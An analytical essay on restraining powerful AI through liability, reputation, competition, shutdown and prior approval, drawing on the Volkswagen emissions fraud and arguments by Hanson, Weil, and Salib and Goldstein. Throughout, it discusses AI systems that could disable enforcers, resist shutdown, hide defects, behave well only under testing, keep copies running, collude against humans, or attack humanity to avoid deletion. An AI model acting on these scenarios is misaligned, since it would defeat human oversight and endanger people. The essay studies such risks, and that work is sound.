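# Societal and technical controls on a powerful AI system

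## Two ways to restrain a powerful AI system

A powerful AI system is one that can pursue goals over long periods with little supervision and can do harm that is hard to undo. People can try to restrain such a system with societal or technical controls. Societal controls are the pressures that already restrain companies, governments and individuals: liability, loss of reputation, market competition and political opposition. Technical controls let people switch the system off or hold back its actions until somebody approves them. Societal controls developed for people and the organisations they run, so it is an open question how well they would work on machines.

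AI agents have made the question practical. An AI agent takes actions through tools such as code, browsers and accounts, as well as producing text. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) describes how an agent can take an open-ended goal such as market research, plan the work and carry it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous technologies, describes a scale of freedom that runs from a tool that only proposes actions for a person to approve to a system that runs continuously with a human override as the only check. Powerful AI systems belong near the end with the most freedom. Such a system may do exactly what its developer (the company that trains it and usually also runs it) intended. The fear is that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users do not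 want.

### The six controls

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. A shopkeeper mops up a spill partly because a customer who slips may sue. Reputation works because people refuse to deal with someone who has behaved badly. Its strong form is exclusion, as when an online marketplace bars a seller after a run of complaints. Market competition lets customers go elsewhere. A café that doubles its prices loses its regulars to the café next door, unless the two owners collude, meaning that they cooperate at everyone else's expense when they are supposed to be rivals. A political coalition lets parties who are weak alone act together against a strong one, as the residents of a street do when they jointly oppose a nightclub's licence.

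These controls work mainly by deterrence, meaning that the actor holds back because it expects a loss if it misbehaves. The enforcer, who imposes the loss, may be a court, a regulator, a trading partner, a rival or a coalition. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that such threats, more than altruism, keep most people within the law.

A shutdown control, popularly called a "kill switch", is any means of halting a running AI system, like the red button that stops an escalator. Prior approval is a rule that a person or an automatic check must allow an action before it goes ahead, just as a club's bank account might require two signatures for a large payment. Perez notes that computer-security specialists recommend human approval before consequential actions as a preventive measure, but that it does nothing to halt a system already running.

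Both technical controls work because of how AI agents are built, and neither depends on the system having anything to lose. When a language model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request in text. An ordinary program that holds the account password then executes the request and sends the email. Before that happens, an approver can hold the request, or an operator can cut the agent off by revoking the password or severing the connection. As Perez points out, cutting the agent off works whatever the model produces.

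### The developer and the system are different targets

Law and markets already influence developers, who have money, customers and a reputation to protect, and executives whom a court can summon. The prospect of damages may lead a developer to test a system for longer or install a better shutdown control, so a societal control can restrain the AI system indirectly. This works only if the threat changes what the developer does and the developer is able to change what the system does.

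Either link can break. Attribution, which means establishing which system and which company did a harmful act, may fail, and then no developer feels the threat. A developer may also be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm it has caused. Or it may take the threat seriously but be unable to act, because it has lost control of the system or has released an open-weight model, whose published files let anyone run a copy beyond the developer's control.

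*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, acknowledges that it is less obvious how to punish an AI system than how to punish its developers and users. It surveys proposals for adapting human penalties to machines, such as deletion in place of execution and work for the public good in place of a fine. It also relays the objection that companies might shift responsibility onto an AI system whose punishment serves no purpose.

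Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine, a prison term or disgrace would affect them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that punishment acts on an offender's body, assets and feelings, none of which an AI agent has in the conventional sense. It concludes that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on the agent's next act. This lack of evidence does not show that such an effect is impossible.

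*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that developers could, in principle, give a system something to lose. It argues that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that a call to a language model often carries over nothing from the last one unless engineers build in that continuity. But a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown, or hide its defects to keep its authority. Kolt sees a similar problem with money, since an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for. Giving a system more to lose therefore gives an enforcer more to threaten it with, but also gives the system more reason to get out of the enforcer's reach.

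This argument is strongest for today's agents. A powerful AI system that pursues a goal for months needs electricity, computing power and access to accounts, and losing them would set back its goal whether or not it has anything like feelings. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a system will look for the means that takes the fewest resources, whatever its final goal, and that a credible penalty changes which means that is. His penalties include caps on electricity and computing, loss of internet access and the forfeit of a bond posted for good behaviour. The disagreement is therefore partly about which systems each side has in mind.

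However, deterrence does not directly prevent mistakes. Kolt observes that AI agents often cause problems because they lack competence, as when an agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training and responds wrongly. A penalty does not make the agent more competent, though it may push the developer to test more carefully. Prior approval can prevent the error if the approver recognises it.

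### The deterrence condition

An actor that weighs consequences holds back from a forbidden act if

p × S > g

where p is the chance that an enforcer catches and punishes it, S is the loss it then suffers, and g is what it gains from the act. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 50 and the chance of punishment is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, which exceeds 10, so the actor holds back. The enforcer does not have to catch everybody. In this example any chance above 0.2 is enough.

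The calculation holds only if the enforcer survives the act. Suppose the act also has a 0.6 chance of disabling the enforcer, for instance by destroying records that a regulator would need. The actor is then punished only if the enforcer survives (a 0.4 chance) and catches the actor (also a 0.4 chance), so the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 8. This is less than 10, so deterrence fails even though the penalty is unchanged.

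With these numbers, deterrence fails once the chance of disabling the enforcer exceeds 0.5. A harsher penalty could restore it, but the loss would have to exceed 62.5 at a chance of 0.6 and 500 at 0.95. Penalties are also limited, since a court cannot take more than a developer owns and an operator can delete a system only once. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an attack on the enforcer attracts attention and so raises the chance of punishment. It still shows why a record of successful deterrence among ordinary companies is weak evidence that deterrence would work on an actor that can defeat its regulator.

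Somebody also has to be willing to punish. Thompson models this as a game between humanity and a misaligned superintelligence, a system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The system needs zinc, which people own, and it moves first by either buying the zinc or stealing it. If it steals, people choose whether to punish it or let the theft pass. Thompson reasons backwards from that last choice. People will punish if doing so harms them less than tolerating the theft, so a system that foresees their choice buys the zinc in that case and steals it otherwise. Suppose a theft does damage worth 20, but shutting the system off would do damage worth 30 because hospitals have come to depend on it. People would then let the theft pass, so p is zero however good they are at detecting theft.

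Thompson next supposes a system stronger than any government, able to undo or evade every punishment. Rivals may still restrain it. If people can move their production to the territory of another, equally strong AI system, the local one loses future income whenever it takes too much. Suppose it could either seize 10 today and only 2 in each later period, or skim 6 in every period. By Thompson's formula, it skims if it values income one period ahead at least half as much as income today, and otherwise it takes everything. People lose out even when it skims, since skimming is a milder form of theft, and the restraint fails if people cannot move or if the AI systems collude. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would want what people produce, which a sceptic will dispute first.

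This arithmetic describes what the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives three reasons why treating AI agents as bad men, and so relying on sanctions, may fail. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even a sanction that people can impose may not deter an agent, because its motivations may differ greatly from those of a person or a company. Kolt's alternative, drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is an agent that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct and would therefore comply without any threat. Kolt regards this as an open research problem, and notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test while missing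 its purpose. An agent might therefore appear law-abiding when tested without actually being so.

### The stopping condition

A shutdown control works only if detecting a problem, deciding what to do, and carrying out the halt together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. The halt must also reach every running copy of the system.

An escalator accident shows how a stop can fail even when the button works. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button within reach, before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and the button would have stopped the escalator immediately, so the entire delay was in deciding to press it.

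An AI agent can leave far less time to intervene. Suppose one starts selling off an investor's portfolio and will finish in thirty seconds. A monitor raises the alarm after five seconds, the person on duty needs ten minutes to understand it, and revoking the agent's access takes one second. The halt comes almost ten minutes too late, and a faster switch would not help. Requiring prior approval would make the sale wait for the approver, but it would also delay every harmless sale, and it works only if the approver actually checks each one.

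Detection can also be the slow part. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable-looking step at a time, so that no single step would justify a halt. Deciding whether to halt a system takes longer when stopping is itself dangerous. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut it down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. Stopping an AI system in charge of such equipment would require the same care.

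A system may also be running as many copies, and if one copy is enough to do the damage, halting ninety-nine out of a hundred achieves very little. One company may train the model, another may deploy it and a third may own the computers, and each can stop only its own part. An agent may have created other agents to help with its task, and instructions it has already sent will still take effect after it stops. A capable system might work against the halt by hiding evidence or getting around the switch. Researchers have used a model called the off-switch game to study when a machine would let a person turn it off.

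Perez examines any stop by asking what it is technically possible to halt, who has the authority, what evidence justifies the decision and whose knowledge counts. A comparison that takes in societal controls as well needs a slightly different set of questions for each incident, law or proposal:

- Whom did the control restrain, the developer or the AI system?
- Who imposed it?
- How fast did it take effect, measured against the speed of the harm?
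- On what evidence did the enforcer or operator act, and could the system have tampered with it?
- Would the same control work on a stronger system, one better able to disable its enforcer or to keep a copy running elsewhere?

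## Volkswagen and the argument that AI can be restrained as companies are

Large companies are the closest thing to a powerful AI system that society already has to control. A company can know more than any of its employees, pursue a goal for decades and hide what it is doing from regulators. The German carmaker Volkswagen did all of this when it cheated American emissions tests, and prosecutors later detailed who caught it, how long that took and what it cost.

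### How the fraud worked and who found it

Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. They realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would buy, so they used software to cheat the test. Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let it drive in place, following a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and the German broadcaster DW puts the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

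Volkswagen made the deception more effective over time. Around 2012 parts of some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that long spells in test mode were straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only after recognising a test. They also made the recognition more reliable by adding a check on the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

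Regulators certified the cars year after year. James Liang, the engineer who calibrated the software to recognise American tests, admitted that employees had met regulators for more than eight years and that his co-conspirators lied to the regulators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not recognise a test. Their study, published in March 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, showed that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. The cars had then been on sale for about five years. Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent-sounding mechanical explanations for another 18 months, and the public learned the truth in September 2015,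 nine years after the design work began.

Competition did not expose the fraud, and the market rewarded it while it stayed hidden. Drivers cannot measure nitrogen oxides while driving, and the software also improved fuel economy, which Volkswagen advertised.

### What the penalties reached

The eventual penalties were very large. In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, including up to $10.03 billion for American customers, according to the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency. The FTC later reported that Volkswagen and Porsche had repaid more than $9.5 billion to people who had bought or leased over 550,000 cars, or roughly $17,000 a car. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accept an independent monitor for at least three years. In 2020 the news site Rappler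 put the expected total bill at more than €30 billion.

Two employees went to prison in the United States. Liang received 40 months, which reflected his cooperation with prosecutors. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's American environmental office, received 84 months and a $400,000 penalty, the maximum under his plea deal according to Davies (2017), in *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence*. But Schmidt admitted only to joining the scheme in the summer of 2015, when he learned of the software and helped to hide it from regulators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. Who went to prison depended partly on whom American courts could reach. When prosecutors announced the charges against six executives and employees, only Schmidt was in American custody, because agents had arrested him during a visit to Miami.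 Prosecutors believed the other five were in Germany.

Investors reacted much faster than the courts, and more strongly than customers. Volkswagen's shares lost 40% of their value in two days, about €30 billion, and were still around 20% down a year later, according to IndustryWeek's *One Year On, Can VW Leave 'Dieselgate' Behind?* (2016). Damage to reputation alone was a weak punishment, however, as the Volkswagen brand's worldwide sales fell by only 0.2% over the first eight months of 2016. By late 2017 the company was predicting record deliveries, according to Reuters reporting cited in CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Exec Oliver Schmidt Sentenced To 7 Years In Prison* (2017). The company's annual report links the fall in the shares to public speculation about the consequences, which suggests that investors feared legal bills more than a loss of customers.

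The sums also show how deterrence can fail against an actor with a great deal to lose. Suppose the company had expected the fraud to bring in €3 billion and known that being caught would cost €30 billion. Any chance of punishment above 10% should then have deterred it. Either the people involved thought detection was less likely than that, or they did not expect to bear the loss themselves. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of them, since a manager may gain a promotion from a fraud while shareholders bear the later losses. The judge told Schmidt at his sentencing that he had seen the affair as a chance to climb the corporate ladder.

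Courts could take Volkswagen's money and imprison its employees. Nobody punished the software, which would have been pointless. Owners returned their cars or had them modified. The software had no goals of its own and did what its designers intended, so there were always people who knew about the cheating and could eventually confess. If a misaligned AI system learned to behave well only during tests, there might be nobody who knew. Volkswagen destroyed documents but could not stop the courts from acting. The case is good evidence that the law can punish a powerful organisation that remains within its reach, but rather poor evidence that it can do so quickly.

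### Hanson's argument

In a Quillette essay, Robin Hanson argues that people already live, mostly in peace, among organisations far more capable than any individual, and that the arrangements which make this possible should work for AI too. His argument does not depend on companies being honest. He says today's AIs come mainly from large companies, non-profits and governments, which monitor and test them because testing is cheap and because they would have to answer for any damage or embarrassment. He expects change to be fast but gradual, with no single invention transforming everything, so he expects the best AI in each area to have many rivals of similar ability.

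Law and competition then push each supplier towards AIs that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. Mistakes mostly hurt the organisation that made the system and the customers who use it, so both have reason to look for them. Hanson compares the worst failures to a military coup or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for those involved but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. Where outsiders might lose more than the organisation, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance. He thinks competition only rarely leads firms to cheat customers in ways they cannot see or to pollute a little, though Volkswagen did both at once.

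Hanson thinks threats do more than kindness to keep people within the law, so people could live alongside an AI that doesn't share their values. He had made a similar case in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. People once feared every stranger, Hanson writes, but learned to keep the peace with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These methods require only that each side knows what behaviour to expect and can translate what the other says. A pensioner choosing a country to retire to would care more about whether its people respected her savings than whether they shared her tastes.

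Hanson also allows for some self-serving behaviour. Managers usually benefit when owners cannot follow what they do, either through higher rewards or through small abuses, and economists call this benefit an agency rent. An AI doing work that its owner could not understand would collect such rents too. Hanson says that the economic literature so far does not support the fear that these rents would grow as AIs became more intelligent than their owners. He adds that AIs would be roughly human in thought and behaviour, because people would design them to fit into human jobs. This claim is weaker, because a system with quite different aims might do a job just as well until circumstances changed. Hanson answers that humans also deceive when they can get away with it, which is why employers and regulators test people in unusual situations. The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen were such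 a test, though they came five years late.

### Whether ordinary institutions push towards safety

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, institutions will have time to learn, and an inquiry that takes several years, as Volkswagen's did, is less worrying because AI will also take years to reach the places where it could do most harm.

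They trust competition less than Hanson does. American steamboat operators, mines, meatpackers and clothing factories all went through periods of cutting corners on safety to keep up with competitors. They argue this happened because consumers could not judge safety and firms could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Regulation ended these races by using inspections, standards or liability to make firms bear the cost themselves. They expect sector-by-sector regulation to do the same for AI.

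Self-driving cars are their main modern example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and led the field in safety, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety partly explains these outcomes. Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and a crash on a public street is much easier to notice than nitrogen oxides or a flaw hidden in a model. The authors also say that things went differently in social media.

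More recently, Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. He found that in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, the system was not stopped after the harm began. Where somebody could have stopped it but did not, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and AI agents, the missing element was mostly technical. The 80% figure is evidence against the idea that institutions generally step in once something has gone wrong. It does not measure how well liability deters developers, because a list of incidents leaves out every harm that the threat of a lawsuit prevented.

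### Could law protect people from AIs that do not care about them?

One argument for Hanson's faith in law does not assume any goodwill. It applies to a group in which nobody is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else, and the constant fighting harms them all. Law is in effect a promise by a very large majority to side with anyone who is attacked. A robber who could easily defeat his victim cannot defeat the majority, so the weak are safe even among people who do not care about them.

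The promise lasts only if the majority itself does not decide to rob the weak. One obstacle to such a plot is that the organiser must recruit a majority without anyone reporting it. Suppose there are 100 equally strong parties, so the organiser has to win over 50 others, and each one approached has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If three parties together are stronger than everyone else combined, an organiser among them needs only two recruits, and the chance that nobody reports the plot is 0.95², or about 90%.

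Potential plotters also have to worry that they might be robbed next. If a successful seizure would bring each member of the majority 5 but add a 10% chance of losing 100 in a later seizure, the expected loss of 10 would exceed the gain. Hanson also relies on this fear to explain why coalitions rarely seize other people's property. Neither obstacle depends on compassion, so both could restrain AIs that had none. Compassion and conformity probably also help keep human societies lawful, but it is hard to say how much, because law has only ever operated among people who mostly have both.

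The argument is weaker for AI because the plotters may not be independent. Copies of the same model are likely to respond to a proposal in the same way, so a hundred copies might all keep quiet or all report the plot, much as a single party would. The argument is also weaker if supposedly rival AIs would collude, and experiments with price-setting agents provide some evidence on whether they would.

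The other weakness is that the line between humans and AIs is an obvious place for seizures to stop. A majority of AIs might agree to rob only humans, and each could feel fairly sure of not being next. If the added risk of a later loss fell from 10% to 1%, the expected loss would be only 1 against a gain of 5, so each AI would expect to gain from the seizure. This is a reason to avoid separate legal systems and communities. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and AIs live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. This advice is sensible but helps little if AIs come to hold most of the physical and economic power. The majority that upholds the law would then consist mainly of AIs, and people would be safe only as long as protecting them suited that majority.

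### Whether power stays spread out

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagined a company run by software trained to maximise profit through reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The company would sell widgets, but it would also influence government policy and extort or manipulate others. Christiano thought such companies would probably benefit people as long as existing law could govern them, but he expected them to become much more powerful than their owners or law enforcement as AI improved. Hanson replied in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* that, unless one AI suddenly leaps ahead, most other organisations, including government and the courts, will have similar abilities. He argued that these companies should then find it little easier to evade contracts or regulations than companies do today.

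The Volkswagen case fits this reply fairly well. The company knew far more about its engines than the regulators did, but a university team with portable equipment was good enough to catch it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system towards a reward that a computer can easily calculate, and Christiano also worried that he saw no ready way to make the system pursue what people actually want. A government that trained its own AI to police AI-run companies would face the same difficulty, even if its AI were as strong as theirs. The American emissions test was an easily calculated target, and Volkswagen's engineers met it while defeating its purpose. Hanson concedes that it might be hard to trust one of these companies to run a charity, though he would trust it more readily to earn a financial return. Enforcing the law seems closer to running a charity, because the number of cases closed is a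 poor measure of justice.

Critics who expect a sudden leap reject the comparison with companies. A 2023 reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, accepts that large organisations are in some sense superintelligent but expects AIs to be much more so. In that case, experience of managing companies would be of little use in managing AIs. The central disagreement is over "foom", a nickname for one AI growing rapidly from a tiny part of the world economy to more than the rest combined. Hanson objects that the AI's owner would have to keep the key innovation from every rival, and that the AI would have to coordinate its own enormous growth. The reply answers that a superintelligence could build a productive economy from scratch and would find coordination easy.

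A commenter on Hanson's side pointed out a gap in this answer: the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown the others, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter replied that developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt training when a system acquired them. This is a better explanation, but it describes how developers worked in 2023, and they can change that. Hanson's defender was less convincing in suggesting that a firm would notice trouble through falling revenue. A misaligned system would have no reason to drive customers away before it was ready to act, just as Volkswagen's sales gave no warning of its fraud.

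The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same difficulty in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). What he called incentive methods place a system in an environment where good behaviour serves its own goals, much as fines and customers give a company reason to behave well. He also discussed methods that limit what a system can do, such as confining it or restricting its abilities. Incentives, like deterrence in general, stop working once the system can overpower whoever would impose them.

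Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent that situation. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable system with few permissions has little power. They therefore recommend audits, live monitoring, automatic stops at preset limits and giving each system only the access that its task requires. They expect market forces to favour such controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They admit that a company might be an exception if it became so large that its failure would do enormous damage before the market could punish it, for example if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They would keep power decentralised to prevent this, so their case rests on the same premise as Hanson's.

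How far ahead one developer can get depends on the speed of growth as well as on the length of its lead. If two developers follow the same path, one of them a fixed time behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as noting that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and might double every few months after a transition to AI. With a doubling time of fifteen years, a six-month lead puts the leader about 2% ahead. With a doubling time of three months, the same lead makes it four times as strong as its rival, but ten such rivals together are still two and a half times as strong as the leader. Law could survive that, provided that the rivals acted together and wanted to uphold it. With a doubling time of one week, the leader is about 67 million times as strong as a rival, and no realistic number of rivals could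 restrain it.

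## Making the developer or the AI system pay for harm

Volkswagen could afford to pay its fines and compensate its customers. An AI developer might cause harm that costs many times more than everything it owns, and no court could collect the difference. Some legal scholars therefore want to change how much developers pay and when they pay it. Others want AI systems to own property that courts could take.

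### Why liability weakens as the harm grows

The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling risk in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay if harm follows, while regulation sets the precautions in advance. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

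Liability leaves decisions about testing to the developer, which usually knows its own model better than a regulator does and so can better judge which tests are worth the money. Liability also costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors must visit every company, including the careful ones. These are good reasons to rely on lawsuits when a chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy.

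A developer's ability to pay matters more as the harm grows. Suppose a developer owns $5 billion, and a precaution costing $20 million would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth five times its price. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million, and skipping the precaution saves it money. This is the judgment-proof problem. Higher damages would not solve it, because the developer could not pay even the original $100 billion.

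Lawsuits also become less likely when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to whoever caused it. An AI agent running on rented computers under a stolen account might leave victims with nobody to sue. There might be no working court after the worst catastrophes. Even the developer's advantage in knowledge shrinks, since nobody has past catastrophes to learn from and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Shavell concluded that society should usually combine liability with regulation, and the case for doing so seems especially strong for powerful AI.

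### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that if a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, courts should charge it for the risk of one while it can still pay. They would do this after a near miss, a smaller accident suggesting that something much worse could have happened. In one of his examples, an AI system struggles to recruit volunteers for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The injuries might be modest, but the behaviour would show that the system was misaligned and would harm people to finish its task.

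Ordinary damages would cover the injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk, meaning the chance of harm too large for any company or insurer to cover. The right amount is

punitive damages = q × L ÷ w

where q is the chance that releasing the system causes an uninsurable catastrophe, L is the loss in that catastrophe, and w is the chance that the release leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. Suppose q is 1 in 100,000, L is $1 trillion and w is 1 in 100. The expected catastrophic loss is $10 million. The developer pays only one time in a hundred, so the award has to be $1 billion for its expected payment to match the risk it created.

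American courts would find such an award hard to justify. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the volunteers' injuries came to $2 million, the award above would be 500 times that amount. A jury would also have to estimate q, and an estimate ten times too low would make the penalty ten times too small.

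The award needed to cover a risk of human extinction could be more than any company could pay. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 100, the award would have to be $8 trillion. The method could cover the largest risks only if near misses were far more common than that, and a misaligned system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might cause none at all. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful against systems that are dangerous and clumsy, because they will probably cause a smaller accident first.

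### Insurance and current law

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, an idea Hanson has considered too. Insurance helps with the judgment-proof problem because the insurer's money is available even if the developer's runs out. The insurer also does, in effect, some of a regulator's work. Because it loses money if it does that work badly, it has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky systems and refuse to cover the worst.

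Suppose the law required the developer with $5 billion in assets to carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover against the $100 billion accident. Whether the developer took the $20 million precaution would depend on the amount required. With $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for the 1-in-1,000 risk would be about $100 million, and the precaution would pay for itself. With only $10 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $10 million, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

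Insurers may be unable to provide that much. The reinsurer Munich Re put insured losses from all natural disasters in 2024, a bad year, at about $140 billion, so a single policy at the top of the range could cost insurers most of that amount. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 3% of $10 billion, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

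Many insurers are also wary of smaller claims. In January 2026 the insurance-data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, including policies at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty chatbots. Insurers can price these policies because the errors are frequent, limited and mostly independent of one another, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day.

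In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mainly on state law. They can try to show that a developer was careless or that its product was defective, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot that a mother blamed for her son's suicide. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that break its safety and disclosure rules, but it does not require them to compensate victims.

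The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules should help victims who otherwise could not bring a case, but the directive does not require insurance or cover purely financial losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which could include some open-weight models. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

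### Present law as a prisoner's dilemma

Liability for developers also assumes that they can control what their systems do. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that rules designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems operate without human oversight. They propose giving capable systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. These rights are meant to protect people, and the argument for them does not depend on the systems being conscious.

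Under present law an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it. The developer has good reason to do so if the system is misaligned, because a system that shares 40% of its goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. A misaligned system with long-term goals can therefore expect to lose everything however well it behaves. Only the extra loss from misbehaving counts toward S in the deterrence condition p × S > g, and for this system that loss is close to zero. Salib and Goldstein conclude that legal penalties alone would add almost nothing.

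They model the situation as a game in which the AI and humanity each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then humanity's.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Both sides aim for a permanent victory, because an opponent that recovers can strike back. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which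 both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which is an assumption. If a lone attacker gained 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the war destroyed most of what it hoped to seize, neither side would want to attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their claim that present law makes conflict almost certain depends on that choice.

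In the model, a right not to be deleted can work by making an obedient AI better off at humanity's expense. If the AI obeys and humans exploit it within the limits of its rights, the payoffs might be 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But suppose that attacking an undefended opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than 3,000, so no such bargain would hold. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that reduced their payoff so much, and the AI would know this.

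### Why small contracts might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein reject a treaty in which humans and the AI promise not to attack each other, because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the treaty and won, there would be no courts left and perhaps no people to bring a case. If humans broke it, they would have destroyed the only party able to sue. By contrast, if one side broke a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine, a court could still order it to pay.

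Buying and selling is also a prisoner's dilemma when nobody enforces promises, because the buyer and the seller would each rather end up with both the goods and the money. In this table the buyer's payoff comes first.

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the bargain** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Seller delivers, buyer does not pay** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer pays, seller does not deliver** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
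| **Neither performs** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A buyer who cheats gains 5 if there is no court. If there is one, the seller sues, the buyer has to pay the price plus some legal costs, and each ends up with 2. Honesty brings each of them 3, so both keep the bargain and usually don't go to court. An AI has no such protection today, so the other party can refuse to pay it and its owner can take whatever it earns.

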